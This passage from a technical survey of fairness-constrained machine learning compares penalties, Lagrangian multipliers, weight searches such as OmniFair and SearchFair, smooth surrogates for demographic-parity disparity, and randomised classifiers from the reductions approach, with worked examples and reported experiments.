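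Barthakur and Chamon tested the approach on demographic parity. Their theory assumes that the model trains to completion between multiplier updates, but in the experiments they took one gradient step at a time. They used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants common in fairness research, with ten random splits into training and test data. A tolerance of 0.0001 produced test disparities similar to those from requiring exact equality, and almost identical final multipliers. A tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably more disparity. The choice of tolerance therefore affected the gap between groups, but these results don't establish how closely a method can hit a level such as 0.05.

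### A direct comparison

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on 400 points in two classes that a straight line can separate. They trained a linear classifier to minimise cross-entropy while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Without that requirement, the average was 50% and the accuracy 99.75%. They tried 20 values, zero and 19 from 0.0001 to 100, both as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. They counted a run as hitting the target if the average ended within one percentage point of 70%.

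None of the 20 penalty weights reached the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes for the Lagrangian method did. The 14 smallest weights left the average probability between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The Lagrangian method missed the target only with the five smallest step sizes, one of which was zero, because the multiplier grew too slowly to reach the necessary level in 10,000 iterations.

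| Setting | Average probability of class 0 | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Penalty weight 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Penalty weight 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% |
| Multiplier step size 0.001 | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| Multiplier step size 0.01 | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| Multiplier step size 100 | 70.0% | 84.3% |

The closest penalised model that met the requirement had an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for the Lagrangian models. It lost those ten points of accuracy by overshooting the required probability by five points. Updating the multiplier increased the median running time over five runs by about 5%, from 5.40 seconds with a fixed penalty to 5.68 seconds.

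The result depends partly on the spacing of the grid. In nearly all the successful runs the multiplier ended at 1.83, between the neighbouring penalty weights of 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a finer sweep may well find a weight in that interval that works. The experiment shows that the useful range of weights was narrow, while step sizes that differed by a factor of tens of thousands all gave the right answer. It does not show that penalties cannot solve this problem.

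The task also limits a prediction rate for everyone together rather than a gap between groups. A limit on D involves two rates, and the smaller group's rate may be hard to estimate from the small batches of data that neural networks train on. The experiment also used average probabilities, which change smoothly with the parameters, whereas disparity in actual decisions jumps as people cross the threshold. The 15-to-0 score is good evidence about how hard the two approaches are to tune, but it doesn't predict how often a lender would hit a disparity of 0.05.

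### Searching for the weight

A practitioner can also keep the penalty and search for a weight that meets the limit. The penalty method in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) retrains the model over a grid of weights and keeps the smallest weight that satisfies the fairness constraints. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) draws candidate weights at random and scores each with five-fold cross-validation. The score is a weighted average of accuracy and fairness, so the user must also choose how to weight those two.

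Ramirez and colleagues illustrate how long it can take to find a suitable penalty weight. They trained a neural network that could keep at most half of its connections active, and searched by repeatedly splitting the interval between a penalty weight that was too small and one that was too large. They needed seven complete training runs to bring the share of active connections within one percentage point of 50%. Missing the target did little harm here, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run. But each run took about eight minutes, and a run could take days for a large model.

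*OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) makes the search more systematic. The user specifies the groups, a measure to compare between them and a tolerance. The system then looks for the most accurate classifier for which the measure differs by no more than the tolerance between any two groups. For demographic parity with two groups, the limit is |D| ≤ δ.

OmniFair enforces the limit by reweighting the training examples, so it works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, group A has the higher approval rate, and λ is 0.1. In group B, people who repaid get a weight of 1.2 and people who defaulted get 0.8. In group A the weights are reversed. Mistakenly rejecting a good borrower from group B now counts more, and mistakenly approving a bad one counts less, so training tends to raise group B's approval rate and lower group A's.

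The search relies on a monotonicity result: as λ increases from zero, D never rises and the error rate never falls. The proof is short. Let λ₁ be smaller than λ₂, and let the best models at those weights have error rates E₁ and E₂ and disparities D₁ and D₂. Since each model is the best at its own weight,

E₁ + λ₁D₁ ≤ E₂ + λ₁D₂ and E₂ + λ₂D₂ ≤ E₁ + λ₂D₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the error rates leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₂ − D₁) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, D₂ cannot be larger than D₁. The first inequality then gives E₁ ≤ E₂ + λ₁(D₂ − D₁), so E₁ cannot be larger than E₂.

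Among the weights that meet the limit, the smallest therefore gives the most accurate model. OmniFair first trains with λ = 0 and stops if that model meets the limit. Otherwise it tries λ = 1 and keeps doubling λ until the model does. It then halves the interval repeatedly, keeping the half that contains the smallest weight that meets the limit, until the interval is narrower than 0.0001. If λ = 1 is large enough, the search takes 14 halvings, or 16 training runs in total.

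The proof does not require convexity, but it also does not guarantee that D falls smoothly as the weight rises. In the cosine problem, the disparity is 1 for every weight below 1 and 0 for every weight above it. A binary search would close in on λ = 1 and return the endpoint with no disparity, however large the tolerance. Monotonicity makes the search efficient, but the search cannot find a model that is not optimal at any weight. The proof also assumes that training finds the best model at each weight, which is rarely certain for a neural network, and it applies only to the training data. Zhang and colleagues measure disparity on separate validation data during the search, and warn that the model may still exceed the limit on unseen data.

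In tests on four datasets with a tolerance of 0.03, using logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, OmniFair lowered average test accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.1 percentage points compared with unconstrained training. It was also about ten times as fast as an earlier Lagrangian method by Agarwal and colleagues, which balances the model against its multipliers. Searching for a fixed weight can therefore be a good way to enforce a stated limit on models that train in seconds.

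The search is harder with several limits, because each needs its own weight and changing one weight can break a limit the model had met. OmniFair adjusts the weight for the most violated limit, then moves to the next, but this process isn't guaranteed to end. On COMPAS, with limits on both demographic parity and the gap in false negative rates, it found a model at a tolerance of 0.03 in about 7 seconds, while a grid search took 96 seconds and found none. At 0.02 neither found a model, which could mean that no suitable model exists or that both searches missed it.

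### The case for a penalty

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the more natural choice when the aim is to discourage disparity rather than keep it below a definite level. A hard limit treats 0.049 as acceptable and 0.051 as unacceptable, and a lender may have no reason to draw the line there. A penalty also keeps pushing disparity down below 0.05, as long as this does little harm to the model's fit, which gives it some appeal to critics who object that a limit gives lenders no reason to do better.

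Penalties are also simple, because they give a single quantity to minimise, work with standard training software and need no multiplier updates. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a Lagrangian method can use most of the same software. They concede that moderate tuning of a penalty often gives an acceptable trade-off, but argue that this is not the same as meeting a requirement. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and damping adds more settings. They respond that the penalised problem is just as non-convex, and that using a penalty only moves the difficulty into choosing the weight.

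Their remaining argument is that a stated limit makes a lender more accountable. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.08 openly relaxes a requirement, while lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.4 has the same effect in the lender's example but can pass for routine tuning. This is a good reason to write δ down, but a lender can do that and still use a penalty. It can publish δ, search for a λ that keeps the disparity within that limit and reject any model that exceeds it, as OmniFair does. The objection applies to a lender that reports only λ, because outsiders cannot tell from λ = 0.7 how far apart the approval rates are.

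## Differentiable substitutes for the disparity

The lender's worked example treated D as a number that training could adjust directly. Real training adjusts the parameters θ, and D changes only when an applicant's score crosses the threshold. If each group has 100 applicants in the training data, D stays at 0.12 until one applicant's score crosses, and then jumps by 0.01.

Gradient-based training relies on how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. For D, that rate is zero almost everywhere and undefined where D jumps. Raising the multiplier does not help, because any multiple of a zero gradient is still zero, so the model would train as if it had no limit.

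The usual remedy is a surrogate. Write f for a person's score, with the threshold at zero. The true disparity averages a step function over each group, worth 1 if f is above zero and 0 otherwise. A surrogate replaces the step with a smooth function g that rises with the score:

D_g(θ) = (average of g(f) in group A) − (average of g(f) in group B).

Training then enforces D_g ≤ τ, where τ is a limit on the surrogate. τ is separate from the tolerance δ and may be in different units. If g turns scores into probabilities, a τ of 0.05 allows the groups' average predicted probabilities to differ by five percentage points. If g is the score itself, the same τ allows the average scores to differ by 0.05, which has no direct meaning in terms of loans. Neither limit guarantees that the groups' approval rates will be within five percentage points of each other.

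### The covariance limit

Zafar and colleagues, who minimise the covariance C in their reversed problem, also use it as a limit:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (s_i − s̄) d_θ(x_i) ≤ c.

Here s_i is 1 for people in group A and 0 for people in group B, s̄ is group A's share of the data, and d_θ(x_i) is the signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive for people the model approves. The sum equals s̄(1 − s̄) times the difference between the groups' average distances, so this is the surrogate with g(f) = f. If the groups are the same size, s̄(1 − s̄) is 1/4, so c = 0.05 allows the averages to differ by up to 0.2.

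In a linear classifier, the covariance is a linear function of the parameters, so adding the limit to a convex loss keeps the problem convex, and a solver can find the best model that meets the limit. The ratio of approval rates, by contrast, is not convex, and it does not change unless someone crosses the decision boundary.

Zafar and colleagues use the covariance as a proxy for their p%-rule. On 4,000 artificial cases, an unconstrained classifier had a ratio of 45% and an accuracy of 0.87. Tightening the covariance limit c in two steps raised the ratio to 70% and then 98%, and lowered the accuracy to 0.82 and then 0.74. The ratio also rose as the covariance fell on two real datasets. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed this relationship, and that an exact conversion from c to p would depend on the classifier and the data. A lender that wants a ratio of 80% therefore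 has to train at several values of c and measure the ratio each time.

Part of the difficulty is that the covariance depends on the scale of d. In a linear classifier, d is a weighted sum of the features, so halving every weight halves the covariance without changing any decisions. Smaller weights also make correct predictions less confident, which raises the loss, but a model can still meet a positive c partly by shrinking its scores.

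### Equal averages, unequal approval rates

Even a covariance of zero does not bound D. In each row of the table, two groups of five people have the same average score.

| Added to every score | Group A's scores | Group B's scores | A approved | B approved | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 80% | 100% | −0.20 |
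| 5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In the first row, one very low score in group A cancels four modest approvals, and group B has the same scores with the signs reversed. Larger groups allow larger gaps. If group A had 99 scores of 1 and one of −99, and group B had the same scores with the signs reversed, D would be 0.98.

The other rows add the same constant to everyone's score. This moves both averages equally, so the covariance stays at zero while D changes size and sign. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that linear surrogates never depend on this constant, the model's intercept. Yet the intercept strongly affects how many people the model approves.

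Equal approval rates don't guarantee a covariance near zero either, although Zafar and colleagues state that they do in a large enough training set. If half of group A scores 3 and half −1, while half of group B scores 1 and half −1, the model approves 50% of each group. But the average scores are 1 and 0, so the covariance is not zero. More data with the same pattern would not close the gap between the averages.

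### What happens in flexible models

Extreme scores are more of a problem in flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible kernel classifier on 1,000 people from Adult, a census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. When they regularised the model only lightly, leaving it free to fit the data closely, changing the limit on the linear surrogate did not affect the true disparity. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the limit by changing a few people's scores without changing the rest. That moves a group's average score a long way but changes few decisions.

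Lohaus and colleagues found a similar mismatch even in simple linear models on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The models predicted whether a person was smiling from 38 descriptive labels, such as black hair or eyeglasses, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained on 10,000 people, tested on the rest and repeated this ten times.

| Linear model | True disparity | Linear surrogate | Error rate |
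|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.25 | 0.51 | 16% |
| Covariance limit of zero | 0.21 | 0.02 | 16% |
| SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.42 | 19% |

The covariance limit almost eliminated the surrogate but reduced the true disparity by only four points. Lohaus and colleagues' SearchFair nearly eliminated the true disparity but left the surrogate at 0.42, so anyone choosing between the models by the surrogate would have picked the one with the larger true disparity.

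### SearchFair's binary search

SearchFair trains with a surrogate but measures the true disparity to decide what to do next. It repeatedly solves

minimise over f: L(f) + λR(f) + βΩ(f),

where R is a convex approximation of the disparity, Ω is a regulariser that keeps the model simple, and β is that regulariser's weight. R approximates D with its sign, so increasing λ can carry the model past parity until it favours the other group. The search has three steps:

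1. Train one model with λ = 0 and another with λ = 1, and check that their true disparities have opposite signs.
2. Train a model at the midpoint and measure its true disparity.
3. Replace whichever end of the interval has a disparity of the same sign, and repeat from step 2.

Ten rounds narrow the interval for λ to about 0.001. SearchFair then keeps the end with the smaller disparity.

The search relies on D changing continuously with λ, so that if D goes from positive to negative as λ increases, it must pass through zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove that D is continuous in λ under several conditions. The most restrictive is that the objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each λ then has a single best model, which changes gradually as λ changes, whereas in the cosine problem the solution jumps. One of the milder conditions is that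 almost nobody sits exactly on the decision boundary.

The theorem concerns the disparity in the whole population. In a training sample, D still moves in steps, so the search can only get close to zero. SearchFair searches for zero disparity, but it could search for a positive tolerance instead, because a disparity that falls continuously from 0.12 to below zero also passes through 0.05. Lohaus and colleagues mention the option of stopping once the disparity is below a threshold.

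The guarantee does not cover accuracy. On Adult, SearchFair and the other methods that reached a low disparity all produced classifiers that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

### When the surrogate outweighs the loss

Bendekgey and Sudderth also train with a surrogate and check the true disparity. They minimise L + λD_g, increasing λ until the true D is within δ. The lender doesn't have to choose τ, and δ still limits the true disparity, at least on the training data. With a loose surrogate, meeting that limit may require pushing D_g well below zero. The procedure fails if no λ brings D within δ, and they prove that some surrogates make this a real risk.

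Consider a feature that is never negative, such as a yes-or-no indicator, and let w be its weight in the score. Let m_A and m_B be the feature's averages in the two groups, with m_A larger. Let q be the sum of the feature over people with a favourable true outcome, divided by N, and let k be the slope of g at very negative scores. The degeneracy theorem says that if k is not zero, then for every λ above

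λ* = q / (k(m_A − m_B)),

the objective L + λD_g falls without limit as w goes to minus infinity.

Once w is very negative, lowering it by one more unit adds about q to the average loss, because the model grows more confident in rejecting people who have the feature and would have repaid. The same change lowers the penalty by λk(m_A − m_B). If the penalty falls by more than the loss rises, every further reduction in w improves the objective. Under the mirror-image condition, w goes to plus infinity for features that are more common in group B.

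Suppose 5% of group A and 1% of group B have some feature, the groups are equally large, and a third of the people with the feature repaid. Then q is 0.01, and for a linear surrogate, where k is 1, λ* is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. With any weight above 0.25, training can keep improving the objective by giving these people ever lower scores. This can reduce the true disparity by at most 0.05, because only 5% of group A has the feature.

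Each feature can have its own critical weight, and the lowest one applies to the whole model. On Adult, the lowest is about 0.066, for an indicator of working in protective services. Above that weight, the model's average log-likelihood collapsed. Accuracy barely changed, because only 4% of people in the data have that job, so a lender that monitored only accuracy and disparity could miss the failure. The linear surrogate failed on Adult before the training disparity reached zero.

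Training can suffer well before the objective diverges. Bendekgey and Sudderth built a small dataset with two features, on which an unconstrained model had an accuracy of 0.89 and a disparity of 0.33. They then added one person from group B whose features were both 1,000, far beyond everyone else's. The unconstrained model already classified this person correctly, so it did not change.

| Model | Disparity | Accuracy without the outlier | Accuracy with the outlier |
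|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With the linear surrogate, this one person's enormous score dominated group B's average. The model could make D_g very negative by raising that score, so even small values of λ shifted training away from prediction. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.53, while the disparity stayed at 0.03. The log-sigmoid sum, one of Bendekgey and Sudderth's surrogates, was unaffected.

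### Bounded and log-sigmoid surrogates

The theorem applies only if g keeps sloping at extreme scores, which suggests the cure. The sigmoid,

σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)),

flattens towards 0 and 1, so its slope is zero at both ends and no single person can contribute more than 1 to a group's total. The price is that the problem is no longer convex, and that the gradient nearly vanishes for people with extreme scores.

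The log-sigmoid sum starts from a different way of writing the disparity:

D = (share of A approved) + (share of B rejected) − 1.

Each approval in group A counts as log₂(1 + e^f) instead of 1, and each rejection in group B as log₂(1 + e^(−f)). These functions are never smaller than the counts they replace, so the surrogate is never below D. Both are also positive, so the surrogate cannot fall below −1 and the objective cannot decrease without limit. In principle, keeping the surrogate at or below 0.05 guarantees that D is also at most 0.05 on the training data.

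That guarantee is too strict to use directly. If two groups had identical scores, D would be zero, but the surrogate would be at least 1, because log₂(1 + e^f) + log₂(1 + e^(−f)) is never less than 2. Getting the surrogate down to 0.05 would require group A to have a lower average score than group B. Lohaus and colleagues found a similar problem with an earlier pair of bounds by Wu and colleagues. On one artificial dataset, no model could satisfy those bounds for any guaranteed limit of 1.13 or less, although D cannot exceed 1. Bendekgey and Sudderth avoid the problem by varying λ and checking D itself.

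Their log-sigmoid difference gives up the guarantee and uses surrogates with the same form as the cross-entropy loss. Adding the penalty to the loss then only reweights the training examples. With equal groups, the weights match those in the OmniFair example. As long as λ is no larger than the smaller group's share of the data, no weight is negative, so the objective is an ordinary weighted loss and cannot fall below zero. With a larger λ, the objective can in theory become degenerate, but Bendekgey and Sudderth never observed this with this surrogate.

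### Images and text

A neural network learns its own features, so training can produce a feature with a very low critical weight. Bendekgey and Sudderth tested this on CelebA, this time with the photographs themselves as the network's input. With the linear surrogate, training degenerated almost immediately, and the average log-likelihood was 1,000 times worse than with the alternatives.

The failure was milder on Faces of the World, another set of photographs, and on Yelp reviews, where a language model predicted whether the reviewer gave at least four stars. The models for both datasets started from pre-trained networks, which may be why. The Yelp results are a weak test of how well a surrogate reduces disparity, because the models' disparities were all below 0.05.

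The new surrogates avoided the collapse, but the log-sigmoid sum gave poorer likelihoods, perhaps because it penalises confident predictions. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the larger datasets, which Bendekgey and Sudderth attribute to additional local optima. Both explanations are conjectures. Bendekgey and Sudderth also tried a reweighting method that sets the weights from the data before training. It often reduced the disparity only slightly, which supports adjusting λ according to the trained model's disparity.

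Bendekgey and Sudderth also object that SearchFair's binary search needs one value of λ that gives a positive disparity and another that gives a negative one, and that with a degenerate surrogate there may be no value that gives a negative one. Lohaus and colleagues had already stated this condition, and their algorithm stops the search if it does not hold. Their experiments also used hinge bounds, which cannot fall without limit. The objection therefore applies more to the claim that almost any convex surrogate will work than to SearchFair as they ran it.

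The objection about convexity is harder to answer. The continuity theorem does not cover neural networks, so for photographs SearchFair had to use a kernel classifier, which was much less accurate than the networks. A binary search over λ for a network could miss the requested level, as OmniFair's search can.

### Steeper surrogates and hard bounds

Avoiding degeneracy does not make τ equal to δ. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call the difference between D and D_g the surrogate-fairness gap. They trained logistic regression with a linear surrogate and found that more than 5% of people in each of the Adult and COMPAS datasets had scores far from the boundary, and nearly all of these people received the positive prediction. Such scores can make the gap large because the surrogate depends on how far each score is above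 the boundary, while D depends only on whether it is above.

Their remedy is a steeper sigmoid, σ(af), with a above 1. A person with a score of 0.3 counts as 0.57 of an approval under the ordinary sigmoid and as 0.95 when a is 10, much closer to the value of 1 used in D. On Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, the steeper sigmoid left less disparity than the unbounded surrogates, and its results varied less between runs. But a steep sigmoid is nearly flat except around a score of 0, like the step function it approximates. At a score of 1, raising a from 1 to 10 cuts the slope from 0.20 to less than 0.001. Yao and colleagues warn that making a too large makes training harder.

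A bounded surrogate also makes it possible to say how far D can exceed τ. Suppose that every approved person's surrogate value is at least 1 − γ and every rejected person's is at most γ. Group A's average is then at least (1 − γ) times its approval rate, and group B's is at most its approval rate plus γ times its rejection rate. Subtracting gives D_g ≥ (1 − γ)D − γ, so

D ≤ (τ + γ)/(1 − γ).

With τ at 0.05 and γ at 0.01, D is at most 0.061. Raising γ to 0.2 raises the bound to 0.31, which is too loose to be much use. People near the threshold violate the assumption, but each one adds at most 1/(2n) to the difference between D and D_g, where n is the size of that person's group, so a few of them make little difference.

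Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, state the bound as τ + γ, which is slightly too small. If a model approves all of group A with surrogate values of 0.99 and rejects all of group B with values of 0.01, D is 1 and D_g is 0.98, but their formula bounds D at 0.99. The error hardly matters when γ is small, and they are still right that a steep surrogate makes the bound useful, provided training holds D_g to τ.

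They therefore impose the limit as a hard constraint instead of adding a penalty. Their surrogate, the smoothed step, begins as a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as the score goes from −0.5 to 0.5. They round off its corners by replacing max(t, 0) with

½(t + √(t² + μ)),

where a smaller μ gives sharper corners. They then steepen the curve by multiplying the score by 50. The training algorithm, sequential quadratic programming, approximates the loss by a quadratic and each limit by a straight line, solves that simpler problem to choose a step, and repeats.

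Khatti and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and on law school records, with race. They set a minimum ratio between the groups' rates, using the weighted form that avoids division, and compared that minimum with the ratio the trained models achieved. Without the factor of 50, models trained with the smoothed step came close to the requested ratio, but those trained with the sigmoid missed it by a wide margin.

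The ordinary sigmoid failed because it varies too little over the range of the networks' outputs. These outputs lie between 0 and 1, so if the approval threshold is 0.5, they can be at most 0.5 away from it, and over that range the sigmoid only rises from 0.38 to 0.62. A model could approve all of one group and none of the other, and the ratio of the surrogate averages would still be at least 0.61. With the factor of 50, the sigmoid rises almost all the way from 0 to 1 over the same range, and both surrogates then followed the requested ratio closely.

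On Adult, the true decisions met the limit almost exactly at floors of 0.8 and 0.9, with accuracies of 81.4% and 80.8%. On the law school data, the model met the 0.8 floor with room to spare, so that floor was not a real test, but at 0.9 the true ratio again matched the limit. These are training results, and Khatti and colleagues report similar ones on test data. They limited the ratio instead of D, but both depend on the same approval rates, so a steep surrogate should work in much the same way for a limit on D.

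A model can meet a limit closely without being useful. When Khatti and colleagues added a second fairness limit on Adult, also at 0.8, the model met both to within 0.001, but its accuracy fell to 75.7%, compared with 75.6% for predicting a low income for everybody.

Steepness did not make training noticeably harder in these experiments, contrary to what Yao and colleagues' warning might suggest, though the training algorithm was also more elaborate than plain gradient descent. The smoothed step was slow, averaging 380 minutes per run on Adult on a laptop, compared with 217 for the sigmoid and 149 for the covariance. Since the steepened sigmoid followed the limit about as well as the smoothed step, it may be the more practical choice. The covariance was faster still, but a practitioner would have to find by trial which value of c produced the ratio they wanted.

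## Randomised classifiers that meet a limit

A steep surrogate can bring a single model's disparity close to δ, but sometimes no single model has the disparity the lender wants. With a randomised classifier, the lender instead draws one of several models at random for each applicant, with stated probabilities, and follows that model's decision.

Suppose one model approves 35% of group A and 33% of group B, and another approves 40% and 28%. Their disparities are 0.02 and 0.12. If the lender uses the first model with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, the expected approval rates are

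group A: 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 40% = 36.5%,

group B: 0.7 × 33% + 0.3 × 28% = 31.5%.

The disparity is now 0.05. To reach any δ between two disparities D₁ and D₂, the lender gives the second model a probability of (δ − D₁)/(D₂ − D₁), which here is 0.03/0.10. Error rates average in the same way, so if the models are wrong 16% and 15% of the time, the mixture is wrong 15.7% of the time. The lender must make a separate draw for each applicant, because if it drew one model for a whole month, that month's disparity would be about 0.02 or 0.12.

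A mixture can also be more accurate than any single model within the same limit. In the cosine problem with a limit of 0.6, the best single solution has a loss of 0.8. Choosing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 with probability 0.4 also gives a disparity of 0.6, but an expected loss of 0.4.

*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only single classifiers with exact parity approve everybody or nobody, and are wrong half the time. A randomised classifier with parity is wrong only 3/8 of the time. The same figures arise if two groups are equally large, everyone in group B looks alike to the lender, and half of group B would repay. The lender can divide group A into two halves, in which 75% and 25% would repay. A single classifier has to treat all of group B alike, so it can reach parity only by approving everybody or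 nobody. A randomised one can approve the better half of group A and each member of group B with probability 1/2. It then misclassifies 25% of group A and 50% of group B, or 3/8 of people overall.

### Training as a game

To find the right mixture, researchers treat the Lagrangian, L + λ(D − δ), as the payoff in a game between two parts of the training algorithm. The model player chooses a model to minimise the payoff, and the constraint player chooses λ to maximise it. The constraint player therefore raises λ when the disparity is above δ, as in gradient descent-ascent. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own choice.

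A convex problem generally has an equilibrium with a single model, and that model solves the constrained problem. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) shows that a non-convex problem may have no such equilibrium. In the cosine problem, the model player's choice jumps from a disparity of 1 to 0 as λ passes 1, and the constraint player keeps moving λ back towards 1. Even at λ = 1, the constraint player can do better by changing λ, whichever solution the model player picks.

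The choices keep cycling, but their average is useful. With a limit of 0.6 and a step size of η, each round at a disparity of 1 raises λ by 0.4η, and each round at 0 lowers it by 0.6η. For λ to stay near 1, the model player must choose the first solution in three rounds out of five. The average disparity is then 0.6, and drawing a model at random from all the rounds reproduces the mixture with a loss of 0.4. Keeping only the last round's model would give a disparity of 0 or 1. Cotter and his co-authors note that, under general conditions, an equilibrium does exist once the players can choose mixtures.

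### The reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, use this game to turn constrained training into a series of ordinary classification problems. They first write the fairness condition in terms of moments, which are averages of some quantity among people who meet a condition. For demographic parity, the moments are each group's approval rate, μ_a, and the overall approval rate, μ. Each group has two limits:

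μ_a − μ ≤ c and μ − μ_a ≤ c.

The limit c applies to each group's distance from the overall rate, so it is not the same as δ. With two groups, group A's distance is D multiplied by group B's share of the population, and group B's distance is D multiplied by group A's share. D can therefore be at most c divided by the larger group's share. For two equally large groups, a tolerance of 0.05 requires a c of 0.025.

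The same form covers equal opportunity and equalised odds, but not predictive parity, because predictive parity compares outcomes among people who received a given prediction, and that set of people changes with the model.

A randomised classifier's error and moments are weighted averages of those of its models. The problem is therefore linear in the probabilities, however complicated the models are, and the game has an equilibrium. The algorithm gives each limit k its own multiplier λ_k, keeps the sum of the multipliers at or below a bound B, and proceeds as follows:

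1. Start with a score s_k of zero for every limit.
2. Set each multiplier to λ_k = B exp(s_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(s_j)).
3. Train the model that minimises the error rate plus the weighted violations.
4. Measure by how much this model exceeds each limit, multiply by the step size η, and add the result to s_k. The result is negative if the model is within the limit.
5. Average the models and the multipliers from all rounds so far. Stop if neither player could gain more than ν by changing its choice, and otherwise return to step 2.

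Step 4 is the exponentiated-gradient update. Adding to a limit's score multiplies the weight on that limit, so a limit that the models keep exceeding quickly gets most of the weight. The 1 in the denominator allows all the multipliers to shrink towards zero if the models meet every limit by a margin.

For the lender with equally large groups, let c be 0.025, B be 1 and η be 10. In the first round all the multipliers are equal, so opposite limits cancel and training produces the unconstrained model, which approves 40% of group A and 28% of group B. Each group's rate is 0.06 from the overall rate of 34%, so it exceeds one of its limits by 0.035 and is within the other by 0.085. Multiplying by η gives scores of 0.35 and −0.85, which make the multipliers about 0.30 and 0.09. Dividing their difference by each group's share, one half, gives 0.42. In the next round, the algorithm adds this amount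 to the penalty for approving anyone in group A and subtracts it for group B.

| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.42 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Group A, defaulted | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Group B, repaid | −0.42 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

The training weight is the difference between the two costs. As in OmniFair, any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can do the training. If the adjustment grew beyond 1, rejecting people in group A who had repaid would have a lower cost than accepting them, and the algorithm would relabel them as defaulters for that round.

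The output is a randomised classifier that picks among the models from all the rounds with equal probability. It requires an applicant's group only if the models use group membership as a feature.

### What the guarantee covers

When the algorithm stops, the output's training error is at most 2ν above that of the best randomised classifier within the limits. If some classifier can meet all the limits, the output exceeds none of them on the training data by more than

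(1 + 2ν)/B.

The constraint player could put its whole weight B on the most violated limit, which adds Bv to the payoff if the violation is v. Near an equilibrium, the output's error plus Bv is at most 2ν more than the error of any classifier that meets the limits. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so Bv is at most 1 + 2ν.

A larger B therefore enforces the limits more tightly, but the algorithm takes longer to run. With ν at 0.01 and B at 100, each group's distance from the overall rate exceeds c by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, or 0.0102. For demographic parity with G groups, the algorithm needs at most 16B² ln(2G + 1)/ν² rounds, or about 2.6 billion for two groups at these settings. It can stop far sooner because it measures its distance from equilibrium as it runs. The bound of 0.0102 is also pessimistic, because it allows for complying to raise the error rate by as much as 1. If complying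 raises the error rate by no more than 0.03, the bound becomes (0.03 + 2ν)/B, which is 0.01 with a B of 5.

The proof assumes that each round finds the best possible model for its weights. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees in their experiments. These minimise a smooth loss instead of the weighted error rate, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. The guarantee for people outside the training data also includes a sampling error, which is largest for small groups.

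Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, law school records and a Dutch census, using 75% of each dataset for training. They ran it at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 and compared it with reweighting the data once, relabelling people near the decision boundary, and moving the thresholds of a finished model. On test data, the randomised classifiers matched or beat all three in their trade-off between error and disparity. Removing most of the disparity usually reduced accuracy only a little, and the relative increase in error was largest on the Dutch census. The paper plots error against each model's actual violation, but doesn't plot that violation against the requested tolerance. The results are therefore good evidence about trade-offs but provide little evidence about how closely the method hits a requested level.

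The original method handles tasks with two classes and usually one fairness definition at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two classes.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, present a meta-algorithm that can also limit differences in predictive parity. This is difficult because each group's figure is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on the classifier. The algorithm fixes a range that every group's figure must fall in, which makes each condition linear. It solves the linear problem for many ranges and keeps the best result. The user sets the tolerance as a minimum ratio between groups.

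### Rate constraints

Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016) showed in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* that many practical requirements are rate constraints, which limit how often a classifier makes positive or negative predictions on particular sets of people. Examples include a limit on D, a minimum rate of correct approvals, and a maximum churn (the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one). Because a limit on D does not involve the true outcome, the lender can enforce this limit on applicants whose repayment it never observed, while still learning to predict repayment from past borrowers.

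Goh and colleagues used randomness within a single model. Their classifier approves a person with score f with probability

σ(f) = max(0, min(1, ½ + f)).

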